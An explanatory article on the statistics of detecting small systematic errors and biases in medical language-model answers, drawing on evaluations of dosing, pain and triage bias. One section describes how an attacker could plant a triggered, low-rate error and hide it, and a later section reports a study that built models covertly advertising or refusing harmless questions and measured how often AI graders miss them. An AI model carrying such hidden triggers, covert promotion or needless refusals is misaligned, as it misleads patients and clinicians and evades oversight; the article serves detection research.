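# Detecting small systematic errors in the answers of medical language models

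## What a small systematic error in medical answers is

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to answer what people write to it. Doctors, nurses and patients ask these programs medical questions, such as what might explain a symptom, which drug and dose suit a patient, and whether two medicines can be taken together. Some of the programs are general-purpose chatbots, and others are assistants for clinicians that search journals and guidelines and cite sources in their answers. All of them make mistakes. A mistake is a systematic error if it recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, so that it does not average out over many answers. Such an error can be small enough that the model is still right nearly always, and it can then be detected only by counting mistakes over many answers.

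TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* summarises a JAMA study of OpenEvidence, the most widely used assistant for clinicians in the United States. In June 2026, its 703,265 active users asked an average of 39.5 questions each, or about 27.8 million in total. (The company supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, though it did not fund the study.) Of the physicians' questions, 33.1% were about treatment and management, and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. According to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026), the treatment questions included choosing drugs, adjusting doses and checking safety. A consistent bias in the answers to such questions could harm patients.

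The percentage of correct answers, the usual measure of quality, is of little help in finding a systematic error. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a comparison of five systems on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with scores from 88.4% to 97.4%. A system that scores 97.4% has 13 wrong answers, and its score is the same whether those errors are scattered across medicine or all concern one drug. Exam questions also represent medical practice poorly. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that physicians now ask these tools millions of questions a week, while evaluators still test them largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions.

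### Ordinary errors in 277 patients

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) shows what the mistakes look like on real records. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, the coded records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to find problems with their medication and propose a remedy. The model had no drug reference or guideline to consult. An experienced clinician graded its output for 277 patients.

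The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician saw a problem, and 12 of the 71 in whom the clinician saw none. But it got all the problems and the remedy right in only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Newer models may well do better, so the kinds of error matter more here than the percentages.

Part of the error was random. The researchers ran the model ten times on each patient's unchanged record, and its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied with an average standard deviation of 0.19. Only 14.2% of patients got nearly the same result every time. When the model initially didn't flag a patient, repeat runs gave the same result only 62.9% of the time. This random variation is a problem for individual patients, but averaging over more runs reduces it.

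The model made other errors repeatedly. It judged creams and other topical preparations as if the patient had swallowed the drug, and so overstated their risk. It also tended to mistake two tablet strengths of one drug for an accidental duplicate. One woman took ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet gives 3.75 mg, and the model recommended stopping the smaller one. It made this mistake even though the researchers had stated in its instructions that such pairs are common good practice. Ten more runs would repeat an error of this kind rather than cancel it out.

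It is not always clear whether an error is random or systematic. In three patients' cases, the model was wrong about what Monomil XL, a brand of heart medicine, contains, but it gave a different wrong answer each time: a blood thinner, a calcium channel blocker and an opioid. A single case is often not enough to tell. A 68-year-old man with a raised creatinine value (a blood marker of poor kidney function) took 5 mg of apixaban, a drug against blood clots, twice a day. The model recommended lowering the dose because of his kidneys, although the guidelines also require an age above 80 or a weight below 60 kg. This might have been a one-off mistake, or the model might apply the same rule to every such patient. Only more answers about similar patients could show which.

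The clinician judged that following the advice would have caused no harm in 48.3% of these failures and only mild harm in 43.5%, so few of them would have given anyone a reason to review the answer.

The grading deserves some caution because one clinician did all of it with the model's output in view, which tends to bias a reader towards agreement. Normand and colleagues tried to measure this effect. The clinician agreed with the model's flags in 95.7% of patients, while they expected at most 87.8% based on the repeated runs. They treat the 7.9-point gap as the minimum effect, but it is better read as a warning sign, because a model's accuracy can exceed its consistency. For example, a model with a 90% chance of being right about each patient, and independent errors between runs, agrees with its own earlier output only 82% of the time.

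### Two invented examples

The errors in the NHS evaluation were frequent enough for one careful reader to find them. Two invented cases show what happens when errors are too rare for that. A hypothetical assistant gives 100,000 answers about medication a month.

In the dosing example, 5,000 of those answers concern patients with poor kidney function, who often need less of a drug because their bodies clear it more slowly. The assistant normally recommends an excessive dose in 0.2% of its answers, whatever the topic, but that rate has risen to 0.6% for the kidney patients. In the preference example, 2,000 answers concern the choice of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Drugs A and B are both acceptable for these patients, but the assistant has begun to recommend drug A a little more often.

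| | Answers a month | Usual | Now | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing example: excessive doses, poor kidney function | 5,000 | 10 (0.2%) | 30 (0.6%) | 20 |
| Dosing example: excessive doses, all other answers | 95,000 | 190 (0.2%) | 190 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Preference example: drug A recommended | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 860 (43%) | 60 |

Both contain a shift, meaning a difference between how often a model gives a certain answer and how often it should, or used to, give it. An excessive dose is a rare error whose rate has tripled, which is a large relative change even though it adds only 20 answers. Recommending drug A is common, and its rate has risen by less than a tenth. Rare errors and small shifts are easily confused, but they pose different problems. A rare error provides few cases to learn from, while a small shift in a common answer provides plenty of cases but is hard to distinguish from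 the ordinary variation among them.

The two errors also differ in whether a grader can find them by checking one answer at a time. A grader is the clinician, fixed rule, or other model that decides if an answer is wrong. A good grader with the patient's kidney values could mark each of the 30 excessive doses as wrong. But a panel of top specialists could read all 860 recommendations of drug A and approve every one, because none is wrong by itself and the lean toward drug A appears only in the total.

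A clinician who reads answers one at a time would notice neither error. Physicians on OpenEvidence asked 37.1 questions a month on average, according to Arab48's account of the JAMA study. If ten of a physician's questions each month concerned poor kidney function, which is a generous assumption, the physician would meet an excessive dose about once in 50 months at the usual rate and about once in 17 at the tripled rate. Even a physician who spotted one could not tell whether it was among the 10 that would have occurred anyway or the 20 that are new. A clinician who tallied 100 answers about anticoagulants would expect 43 recommendations of drug A instead of the previous 40, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about five.

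Checking the references is a limited safeguard. According to SoylentNews, most doctors NBC News asked said they open the sources OpenEvidence links to only after an unexpected result. A dose somewhat too high for a patient with weak kidneys may not look unexpected. Some doctors check more often, and Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* quotes an emergency physician from the NBC News reporting who usually reads the cited papers. In the preference example, reading them would, if anything, make things worse, because the papers do support drug A.

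### Baseline, false alarm, power, prevalence, precision

Counting only helps if the count can be compared with a baseline, such as an earlier version of the model, other topics, other patients, a guideline, or another model. The dosing example has two baselines, since the excess shows against both the assistant's earlier answers and the other 95,000. The preference example is harder because the guideline allows both drugs and doesn't give a correct percentage. The 40% is only the assistant's earlier rate, so a change from it is not necessarily an error. If a new trial had given good reason to prefer drug A, the earlier rate would be the problem.

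In the NHS evaluation, Normand and colleagues used each patient's own record as the baseline. They made three copies of it that differed only in the line giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, and compared the model's scores. The averages were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471. This is decent evidence against a large difference in quality but weaker evidence against a small one, because each average has a standard error of 0.013, which could easily hide a gap of one or two hundredths. Equal scores also wouldn't rule out the model preferring different acceptable drugs for different groups.

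A false alarm is the detection of an error or shift that isn't there. A grader can flag a sound recommendation, or someone can conclude from a whole test that the model has shifted when the error count was high only by chance. Power is the probability that a test detects a shift of a given size if there is one. A monthly test with 80% power for the dosing example would miss the tripled rate in one month out of five. Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a shift reduces false alarms but, for the same number of answers, also reduces power.

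The statistical power to detect a small systematic error depends heavily on the number of answers, and a number that seems large to a clinician can be small for this purpose. If all 277 patients in the NHS evaluation had had poor kidney function, and the model had recommended excessive doses at a rate of 0.6%, the expected number of cases would have been 1.7, and there would have been a 19% chance of seeing none.

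Prevalence is the share of all answers that contain the error, and precision is the share of flagged answers that contain it. Precision depends on prevalence, often more than one would expect. The NHS figures show a small version of this effect, for patients rather than answers. Normand and colleagues deliberately picked many complicated cases, so 74.4% of their sample had a medication problem, and 94.5% of the patients the model flagged had one. For the wider population they estimated a prevalence of 41.5%, and there the precision was 90.2%.

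That decline is mild, but 41.5% is still a very high prevalence. In the dosing example, 220 of 100,000 answers (0.22%) contain an excessive dose. A grader that found all of them but also wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound answers, the false alarm rate in the same population estimate, would flag those 220 and about 7,700 others. Its precision would be below 3%, and a reviewer would read about 35 sound answers for each excessive dose.

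### Where a systematic error comes from

An accidental error is an unintended error that arises when the model is built or run. For instance, a software update might cut the kidney values out of long patient records, and the assistant would then recommend the standard dose. Errors caused by gaps in what the model has learned are also accidental. Normand and colleagues suspect that such a gap caused the duplicate tablets, since the texts available for training seldom describe British prescribing habits explicitly.

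An inherited error was already present in something the model learned from, such as older literature, prescribers' habits, or another model's answers. If doctors favoured drug A for years for reasons that had little to do with patients, a model that learned from their notes may favour it too. Inherited errors are hard to detect by comparing models, because the previous version has the same bias and a competitor's model trained on similar material may have it too.

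A planted error is one that somebody has deliberately put into the model, such as an attacker or researchers testing a detection method. Nobody can tell from the error count alone whether an error was planted, because a bug and a saboteur could each produce 30 excessive doses in 5,000 answers. Planted errors are not always hidden. If someone makes a model double the dose for every kidney patient, the error is planted, but a pharmacist would find it within an hour.

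Someone who plants an error may also try to conceal it. They can, for example, keep its rate below what a plausible test could detect, spread the harm over many topics, or tie the error to a trigger, which is a feature of the question or the patient that makes the error appear. In the dosing example, the 20 extra doses might all belong to patients who also take a particular second drug. Anyone who knew to check those 20 patients would find an excessive dose every time, but everyone else would see only a 0.6% rate among kidney patients.

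## How many answers a test needs, and what pairing saves

A model that recommends drug A 43% of the time will average 860 recommendations per 2,000 answers, but chance typically moves the count by about 22 in either direction. Chance also affected last month's count, so a test has to distinguish the 60 extra recommendations in the preference example from the chance variation in both counts.

### Comparing two percentages

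The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error. For a share p counted over n answers, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, each counted over its own n answers, it is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

A tester who works at the 5% level reports a shift when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a difference that large only 5% of the time. That limits false alarms. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the limit, since four fifths of a bell curve lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true difference must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

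n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 40% and 43%, the bracketed term is 0.2400 + 0.2451, and n is about 4,230 answers per group, or 8,460 in all. With only 2,000 such answers a month, comparing this month with last month has a power of about 49%.

A tester who knows the old rate exactly needs far fewer answers, about 2,100, because only the new count varies. Two years of earlier answers, 48,000 in all, would estimate the old rate almost that well, with a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points. But the old rate is a fair baseline only if the mix of patients and questions has stayed the same for two years, which is a strong assumption.

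| Shift | Answers per group, two groups | Answers, old rate known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 190 |
| 40% to 43% (preference example) | 4,230 | 2,100 |
| 40% to 41% | 37,800 | 18,900 |
| 0.2% to 0.6% (dosing example) | 3,900 | 1,700 |

The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference a third as large takes about nine times as many answers. The dosing example in the last row involves fewer extra answers than the preference example but is easier to detect, because ten errors a month typically vary by about three, and a jump to 30 is far outside that range. The 1,700 in the last cell comes from an exact calculation, because the bell curve is a poor approximation with so few errors and would give 1,450. If someone correctly graded all 5,000 answers about kidney patients and raised the alarm at 18 or more excessive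 doses, the power would be 99%. The difficulty is the grading, because someone has to compare each dose with the patient's record, while checking whether an answer names drug A takes no judgment.

### When the tester finds no error

Suppose a tester reads 3,000 answers and finds no excessive doses. If the true rate of excessive doses is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.1%. Any lower rate would produce this result more than 5% of the time, so the test can't exclude it. In general, if a tester finds no errors in n answers, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

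An error rate of 0.1% means 100 errors a month in 100,000 answers. The limit is also much weaker for any one group of patients. If the tester drew the 3,000 answers at random from all topics, only about 150 concern patients with poor kidney function. For them the rule gives an upper limit of 2%, ten times the usual error rate.

### Ten answers to one vignette

Few testers have 4,230 different patients to ask about. They usually work with vignettes, which are short case descriptions written or adapted for the test. Asking about each of 423 vignettes ten times yields 4,230 answers, but they are not independent, because a model that recommends drug A for a certain patient once will probably do so again.

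The correlation between answers to the same vignette, written ρ, measures this dependence. At ρ = 0 a repeated question is as informative as a new one, and at ρ = 1 the model gives the same answer every time. With m answers to each vignette, N answers in total are worth

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 4,230 answers are worth about 770. If the other group consists of 423 different vignettes with the same correlation, the power drops from 80% to about 22%. More repetition hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 423/0.5, or 846, even if the tester asks about each patient a thousand times.

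The correlation between answers to the same case can be well above 0.5. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had four models repeatedly rate the pain of patients in six invented cases. Differences between the cases accounted for 86% to 100% of the variance in the ratings. The smallest model, llama3.2, gave each case the same rating every time, regardless of the patient, so several hundred of its ratings contain no more information than six.

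### Pairs

The same dependence helps if the tester asks about two versions of each patient that differ in a single detail. Anything else that makes one patient a likelier candidate for drug A than another is present in both versions, so it cancels out when the tester compares the two answers.

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions about anticoagulants to the assistant twice, once with a line saying that the patient has public insurance and once with private insurance. The assistant recommends drug A 400 times in one version and 430 times in the other:

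| | Private: drug A | Private: drug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Public: drug A** | 380 | 20 |
| **Public: drug B** | 50 | 550 |

In 930 pairs the two answers agree, and these pairs carry no information about the effect of insurance. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the other 70. If insurance has no effect, each of them is as likely to have changed towards drug A as away from it, like 70 tosses of a coin. One would expect about 35 in each direction, give or take 4.2. The observed 50 is 3.6 times that margin above 35. The usual form of the test squares this number:

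χ² = (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9

Chance would produce a value this high about once in 3,000 tests, which is a p-value of 0.0003. The net shift is 30 in 1,000, or three percentage points, the same as in the preference example. If the tester had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated groups of 1,000, the p-value would have been 0.17, too high to report a shift.

For 80% power, the number of pairs needed is roughly 2.80² times the share of pairs whose answers differ, divided by the square of the net shift. If 7% of pairs differ and the net shift is three points, the test needs about 610 pairs, or 1,220 answers, instead of the 8,460 answers needed without pairing. Pairing saves more when fewer pairs differ. If the two answers in each pair were independent, 48.6% of pairs would differ and pairing would save nothing.

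The saving is modest for rare errors. In the dosing example, pairing could at best halve the 3,900 answers per group, even if the assistant made all its usual errors in both versions. Pairs that differ in a patient detail can also only reveal a bias that depends on that detail. If the assistant has begun to favour drug A for every patient, it will do so in both versions of each question, and the comparison will show no difference.

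A simpler measure, the share of answers that change, is popular in audits but easy to misread. A language model changes some of its answers even when the question stays the same, as happened in the NHS evaluation. Young and Matthews call the rate of such changes the noise floor. In an earlier audit of theirs, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. But they also cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed 2.5% to 23.7% of their decisions with no change in the question. A tester therefore learns very little from knowing only that 70 of 1,000 answers changed. The evidence of a systematic error is that 50 changed in one direction and 20 in the other.

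### Race and sex in medical answers

Young and Matthews ran their pain audit in November 2026. They used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for Q-Pain, a public collection. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Each case had eight versions, in which the patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. One set of questions stated the patient's race, and another only hinted at it through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioid treatment. Young and Matthews compared the answers for each of the other seven patients with those for the White man in the same case.

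They collected 58,080 answers but did not treat them as independent. For the main analysis, they averaged the differences within each case and then tested whether the averages leaned in one direction. With six cases there are only 64 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, so even if all six averages lean the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. That is too high to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons per model. No result on the six cases could have passed, however many answers were collected, so the argument had to rest on the 50 Q-Pain cases.

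Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Six were significant under a milder correction that counted only the comparisons within one model and outcome, and in all six the Black patient received the higher rating or more opioid. With reasoning on, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered Black men an opioid about ten percentage points more often. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points. These results are good evidence that, for pain ratings, these models don't reproduce the undertreatment of minority patients that researchers have found among doctors, at least when the model answers briefly in a fixed format.

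The evidence is much weaker for the decision to prescribe. Young and Matthews could exclude a difference of five percentage points in 170 of 238 comparisons about offering an opioid, but in only 118 of 238 about the high dose. A difference of three points, as in the preference example, could therefore have gone unnoticed in many of these comparisons. They also report the smallest difference each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.80 standard errors and comes from solving the sample-size formula for the difference. Few auditors report this, although a result of "no difference" is hard to interpret without it.

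Starting both versions from the same random seed, the number that determines a model's chance choices, made the pairs only slightly more alike. In the median configuration that accepted a seed, the answers differed 0.89 times as often with a shared seed as with different seeds. Sharing a seed had no benefit in 11 of the 22 configurations, including every one with reasoning on or at high effort. Most of the saving from pairing therefore has to come from asking about the same case.

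An older and larger audit points the other way. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* summarises work that Omar and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, varying the patient's race, gender, sexuality, income and housing but keeping the symptoms the same. The models more often sent patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations, and offered high-income patients more MRI and CT scans. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, each case had 32 versions, and the differences appeared in all nine models and survived correction for multiple testing. It also reports that the rate of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups was six to seven times that in other groups. This ratio is hard to interpret without the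 underlying rates, since 0.2% against 1.4% and 10% against 70% are both sevenfold differences.

The total of 1.7 million answers is a poor measure of precision. Nine models, 1,000 cases and 32 versions make 288,000 combinations, with about six answers each. For a statement about emergency patients in general, precision depends on the number of cases, which is 1,000. That is still 20 times as many as Q-Pain offers, which may explain part of the disagreement. The rest could come from the task or the age of the models. Omar and colleagues also changed circumstances such as housing and income, which Young and Matthews did not change.

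Results differ between tasks even within one family of models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication than men. Young and Matthews tested several newer Qwen models and found no difference between women and men that remained significant after correction.

### Tone and personal details

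Two other studies changed details that audits of race and sex leave out. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the tone of the clinical note. The researchers wrote one neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis, and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 passages with wording that doubted, blamed or maligned the patient. For instance, a man who still has severe pain in the neutral note "is insisting" that he does in the altered one. Each note had 15 versions with different amounts and types of such language, and each version had 128 combinations of name, age and other personal features, for a total of 1,920 questions per model and condition. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose one of four treatments, which scored 0, 50, 50 or 100 depending on how much they offered the patient.

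All nine models tended towards less treatment when the note contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough for a significant change, and the effect grew steadily with each sentence added, which is hard to attribute to chance. Doubt about the patient's symptoms reduced treatment most, and the most affected condition was fibromyalgia, for which no laboratory test exists. The tone of the note had a much larger effect than the patient's demographic features. Huang and colleagues present the effect sizes only in charts.

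It is less certain that the result would hold for other notes, because there are only four clinical stories. The 128 variants of a note all tell the same story, so they resemble repeated answers to one vignette. The researchers also used a chi-square test for independent groups, although every stigmatizing note was paired with a neutral one. Ignoring the pairs usually makes a test less sensitive, while counting 128 variants as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. It is not obvious which error was larger.

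*Robust or Suggestible?* (Liu, Zhang and Bala, 2025) reports differences in accuracy so large that the choice of test hardly matters. The researchers took 1,000 reports of side effects in cancer patients from a US Food and Drug Administration database. They asked GPT-4o and a smaller medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, whether the side effect would occur, adding one of 25 personal details such as education, religion or housing. When GPT-4o answered as a general practitioner, it was right for 76.3% of patients experiencing homelessness and 51.8% of homeowners. In the same role, the smaller model was right for 73.7% of patients who had not finished high school and 45.9% of those with a postgraduate degree.

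These gaps probably exaggerate what the models would do in practice. Every report describes a side effect that did occur, so "yes" is always the correct answer and accuracy is the share of "yes" answers. The prompt gave the model "yes" as the answer without any personal detail, then added the detail and asked it to re-evaluate. A model that follows instructions may take this as a request to find a reason to change its answer. A control with an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's favourite colour, would have shown how many answers change because of the request alone. The published p-values don't settle this either, because they compare the three roles the model played (general practitioner, specialist and patient), not the personal details.

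### Differences that are not errors

McNemar's test can show that a detail changes the answers, but not that the change is wrong. If a tester adds poor kidney function to a patient's record, a good assistant should often recommend a lower dose. For details like this, the tester has to check each answer against the guideline for that patient and then test whether errors are more common in one version than the other.

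Often no guideline covers social details. Liu, Zhang and Bala treat all 25 in their study as clinically irrelevant and conclude that any variation is bias. This is plausible for religion but less so for housing, since a patient without a home may be unable to store a medicine properly or return for a check-up. Those difficulties could also justify sending some unhoused patients to urgent care sooner. UCSF reports that the differences in Omar and colleagues' audit did not match what doctors would recommend, which weakens this justification but doesn't rule it out for every label.

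The pairs in *Artificial Intolerance* have a related problem. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient sometimes requires more oxycodone, an opioid, than prescribed, while in the other he frequently overuses it and runs out early. These are different facts, although Huang and colleagues state that only the subjective framing differs. A cautious doctor might well respond to them differently, so part of the measured effect may be a reasonable reaction to a changed history. This is harder to argue for the versions with a single altered sentence, most of which change no such fact.

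Young and Matthews faced a milder version of the problem, because sickle cell disease is much more common among Black Americans. They repeated the analysis of their first four models without that case, and no conclusion changed. A more general precaution would be to ask clinicians before the test which details may legitimately affect treatment, because once they have seen the results, they can easily justify almost any difference.

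### Choosing the detail to change

A paired test detects only the effects of what the tester chose to vary. Someone who had varied race and sex in Huang and colleagues' notes, but not tone, would have found small effects and might have concluded that the models were fair.

Very few pairs are enough if the tester correctly guesses what triggers the error. Suppose a second drug triggers the 20 extra doses in the dosing example. If the tester removes that drug from the records of six of these patients and the excessive dose disappears each time, the p-value is 0.031, the same 2/64 as before. A tester who instead changes the patient's age, sex or insurance will find nothing, even with thousands of patients.

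Testing every possible change to a record takes a very large number of pairs. A record with 20 details that are either present or absent allows 20 single changes, 190 combinations of two and 1,140 of three. At 610 pairs per test, the single changes take 12,200 pairs, and the combinations of two take nearly 116,000. About ten of those 190 tests would also give a false alarm at the 5% level, and disproportionality analysis has the same problem. Paired tests work best when researchers already suspect an error because of a complaint, a pattern in the log, or what they know about doctors' habits.

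### Other wordings

A significant result holds for the questions the tester asked, and small changes to those questions can remove it. Young and Matthews used two names for each group in their own six cases. One model, gemma3, appeared to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Nearly all of this difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups' pain ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than his, but only 0.010 points higher than those of Todd Walsh, the second White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the researchers would have attributed the effect of his name to race. They did not test this contrast formally, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

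Their pilot had the opposite problem. The case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. The differences between groups were almost exactly zero, but those two models had not assessed anybody's pain.

How a model is run can also affect its answers. The same Gemma 3 model recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. The two setups differed in several respects, so compression may not be the cause. Still, a hospital can't rely on an audit of a model that runs differently from its own.

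The remedy is to treat wordings as a sample, just like patients. A tester learns more from ten names per group and several phrasings of each question than from the same number of answers to one phrasing, for the same reason that new vignettes are worth more than repeated ones. Varying the wording does not help if the grader is unreliable. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) varied the patient's gender, race and writing style in questions about mental health, and used three small language models to classify the advice. Gender and race made no significant difference to the treatment advice, but writing style did. In OLMo's classifications, patients who wrote with few details were advised to see a doctor more often than patients who wrote with many. In Qwen's classifications of the same answers, they were advised to do so less often,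 so at least one of the two results must be wrong, even though both differences were statistically significant.

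## How grading mistakes hide a small shift

A power of 99% for the dosing example requires someone to grade all 5,000 answers about kidney patients correctly. Few hospitals could spare clinicians for that, so the grader will often be another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it catches 80% of the excessive doses but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers. A typical month then looks like this:

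| | Answers | Excessive doses | Caught | Sound answers flagged | All flags | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor kidney function | 5,000 | 30 | 24 | 249 | 273 | 5.45% |
| All other answers | 95,000 | 190 | 152 | 4,741 | 4,893 | 5.15% |

The true rate among kidney patients is 3.0 times as high as elsewhere, but the flagged share is only 1.06 times as high, with a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 1.19. Since that interval includes 1, the tester has no good evidence of a shift.

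The grader's mistakes shrink the difference between the two groups only from 0.4 to 0.3 percentage points. The false flags matter more because they raise the background rate from 0.2% to more than 5%, which also increases the chance variation. The power to detect the difference falls to about 15%. With two equal groups, reaching 80% power would require about 87,000 answers per group instead of 3,900.

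Even that many answers wouldn't help if the grader's mistakes depend on the topic. A grader that wrongly flags 5.3% of the sound answers about kidney patients and 5% of the others would produce the same two flagged shares without any shift. This could easily happen, because the right dose for a kidney patient is often unusual. The preference example mostly avoids this problem, because a fixed rule can identify drug names with hardly any mistakes.

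### Precision when errors are rare

False flags also waste reviewers' time. Of about 5,200 flags a month, only 176 concern a real excessive dose, so the precision is 3.4%. Bayes' rule gives the precision of any grader:

precision = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

Here π is the prevalence of errors, s is the share of errors the grader catches (its sensitivity), and f is the share of correct answers it wrongly flags. If half of all answers contained an error, the grader in the example would have a precision of 94%. Its precision would fall to 64% at a prevalence of 10% and to 14% at 1%.

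At the dosing example's error rate of 0.22%, catching every error would raise the precision only from 3.4% to 4.2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the grader would have to flag no more than 0.18% of sound answers, or about one in 570. To show that a grader is this good, a tester would need about 1,700 sound answers without a single false flag, by the rule of three.

### Ten kinds of hidden intention

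In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how often language models make both kinds of mistake as graders. They looked for hidden intentions, which they define as covert agendas in a model's answers that can manipulate users. Their ten categories are strategic vagueness, false authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe computer code, covert advertising, political slant, flattery of the user's beliefs, emotional manipulation, and disinformation. In a preliminary check, they gave three publicly available models five prompts per category, and every model produced at least one example. They had written the prompts to elicit the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

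The main test required answers whose correct label was known. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, were set up to show each behaviour on one topic and answer normally otherwise. One version promoted Mercedes whenever a question was about cars, and another refused harmless questions about pizza. Each behaviour was then repeated on a second topic, such as Lenovo laptops or plants, to check whether a detector had merely learned the first topic. This produced about 400 answers per category, half of them with the behaviour.

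Ten language models, and later GPT-5.4, graded the answers under two conditions, one with a description of the behaviour to look for and one with only a general instruction to flag manipulation. The table gives average rates for five of the graders, and its last column applies Bayes' rule to those rates.

| Grader | Told: wrongly flagged | Told: missed | Not told: wrongly flagged | Not told: missed | Not told: precision at 1% prevalence |
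|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 15% | 4% | 40% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% | 1.5% |

Without a description, o3 missed half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged two thirds of the sound ones. When given all ten descriptions at once, o3 still missed 33% of the manipulative answers, and GPT-4.1 missed fewer but wrongly flagged 29% of the sound ones.

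Precision was poor at low prevalence even when the grader knew what to look for. Given a description of excessive caution, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the cases with a precision of 82% in the balanced test. With the same detection and false flag rates, precision would be about 18% at a prevalence of 5%, and less than 1% at 0.22%. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on invented consensus, but that test had only 200 sound answers, so its false flag rate could be as high as 1.5%. Its precision at 0.22% prevalence could then be as low as 13%.

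Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't solve the problem, partly because GPT-5.4 has a lower F1 score than GPT-4.1 when neither is given a description. F1 combines precision with the share of cases caught, and they measured it on a test in which half the answers were manipulative. False flags matter much more when errors are rare, and GPT-5.4 produced about half as many as GPT-4.1. Neither model is a good grader, but by the paper's own argument about prevalence, GPT-5.4 is the better one.

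A description helped on average, but not always with covert advertising, the category closest to the preference example. GPT-5.4 missed 51% of the promotions with the description. Without it, the model missed only 14% but also wrongly flagged more sound answers. The description referred to hidden commercial motives, so it may not have seemed to fit an open recommendation of a Mercedes.

Some of the apparent false flags may have been correct. Three annotators, including two of the paper's authors, checked a tenth of the labels and agreed with between 87.5% and 100% of them, depending on the category. Agreement was lowest for excessive caution and unsafe code. When given a description, GPT-5.4 flagged 55% of the supposedly safe code, but small models may well write insecure code without being told to.

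The test was also easier than real use, because every manipulation was overt, appeared in a single answer and belonged to a clear category. Srivastav and colleagues therefore expect graders to do worse in practice, which is plausible for subtle manipulation. A wrong dose may be easier to grade, though, because graders can check it against the patient's record and the guideline, and they have no similar standard for manipulation. The measured rates therefore don't carry over to medicine, but the effect of low prevalence does, including for graders that read a model's internal state or check answers against a knowledge graph (a database of medical facts).

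### When a different model writes the text

A classifier trained on labelled examples can produce far fewer false flags than a general-purpose model, but it may stop working when the text changes. The classifiers that Srivastav and colleagues trained often failed when a behaviour moved to a new topic, such as from pizza to plants.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, 2026) studied this with advertisements that language models had blended into the answers of AI search engines. They trained seven classifiers on a public collection in which older models, such as GPT-4o, had written the advertisements. Newer models, such as GPT-5 mini, then inserted new advertisements for the same products into the same 1,904 test answers. Some of these used new styles, which were overt or covert and appealed to reason or emotion.

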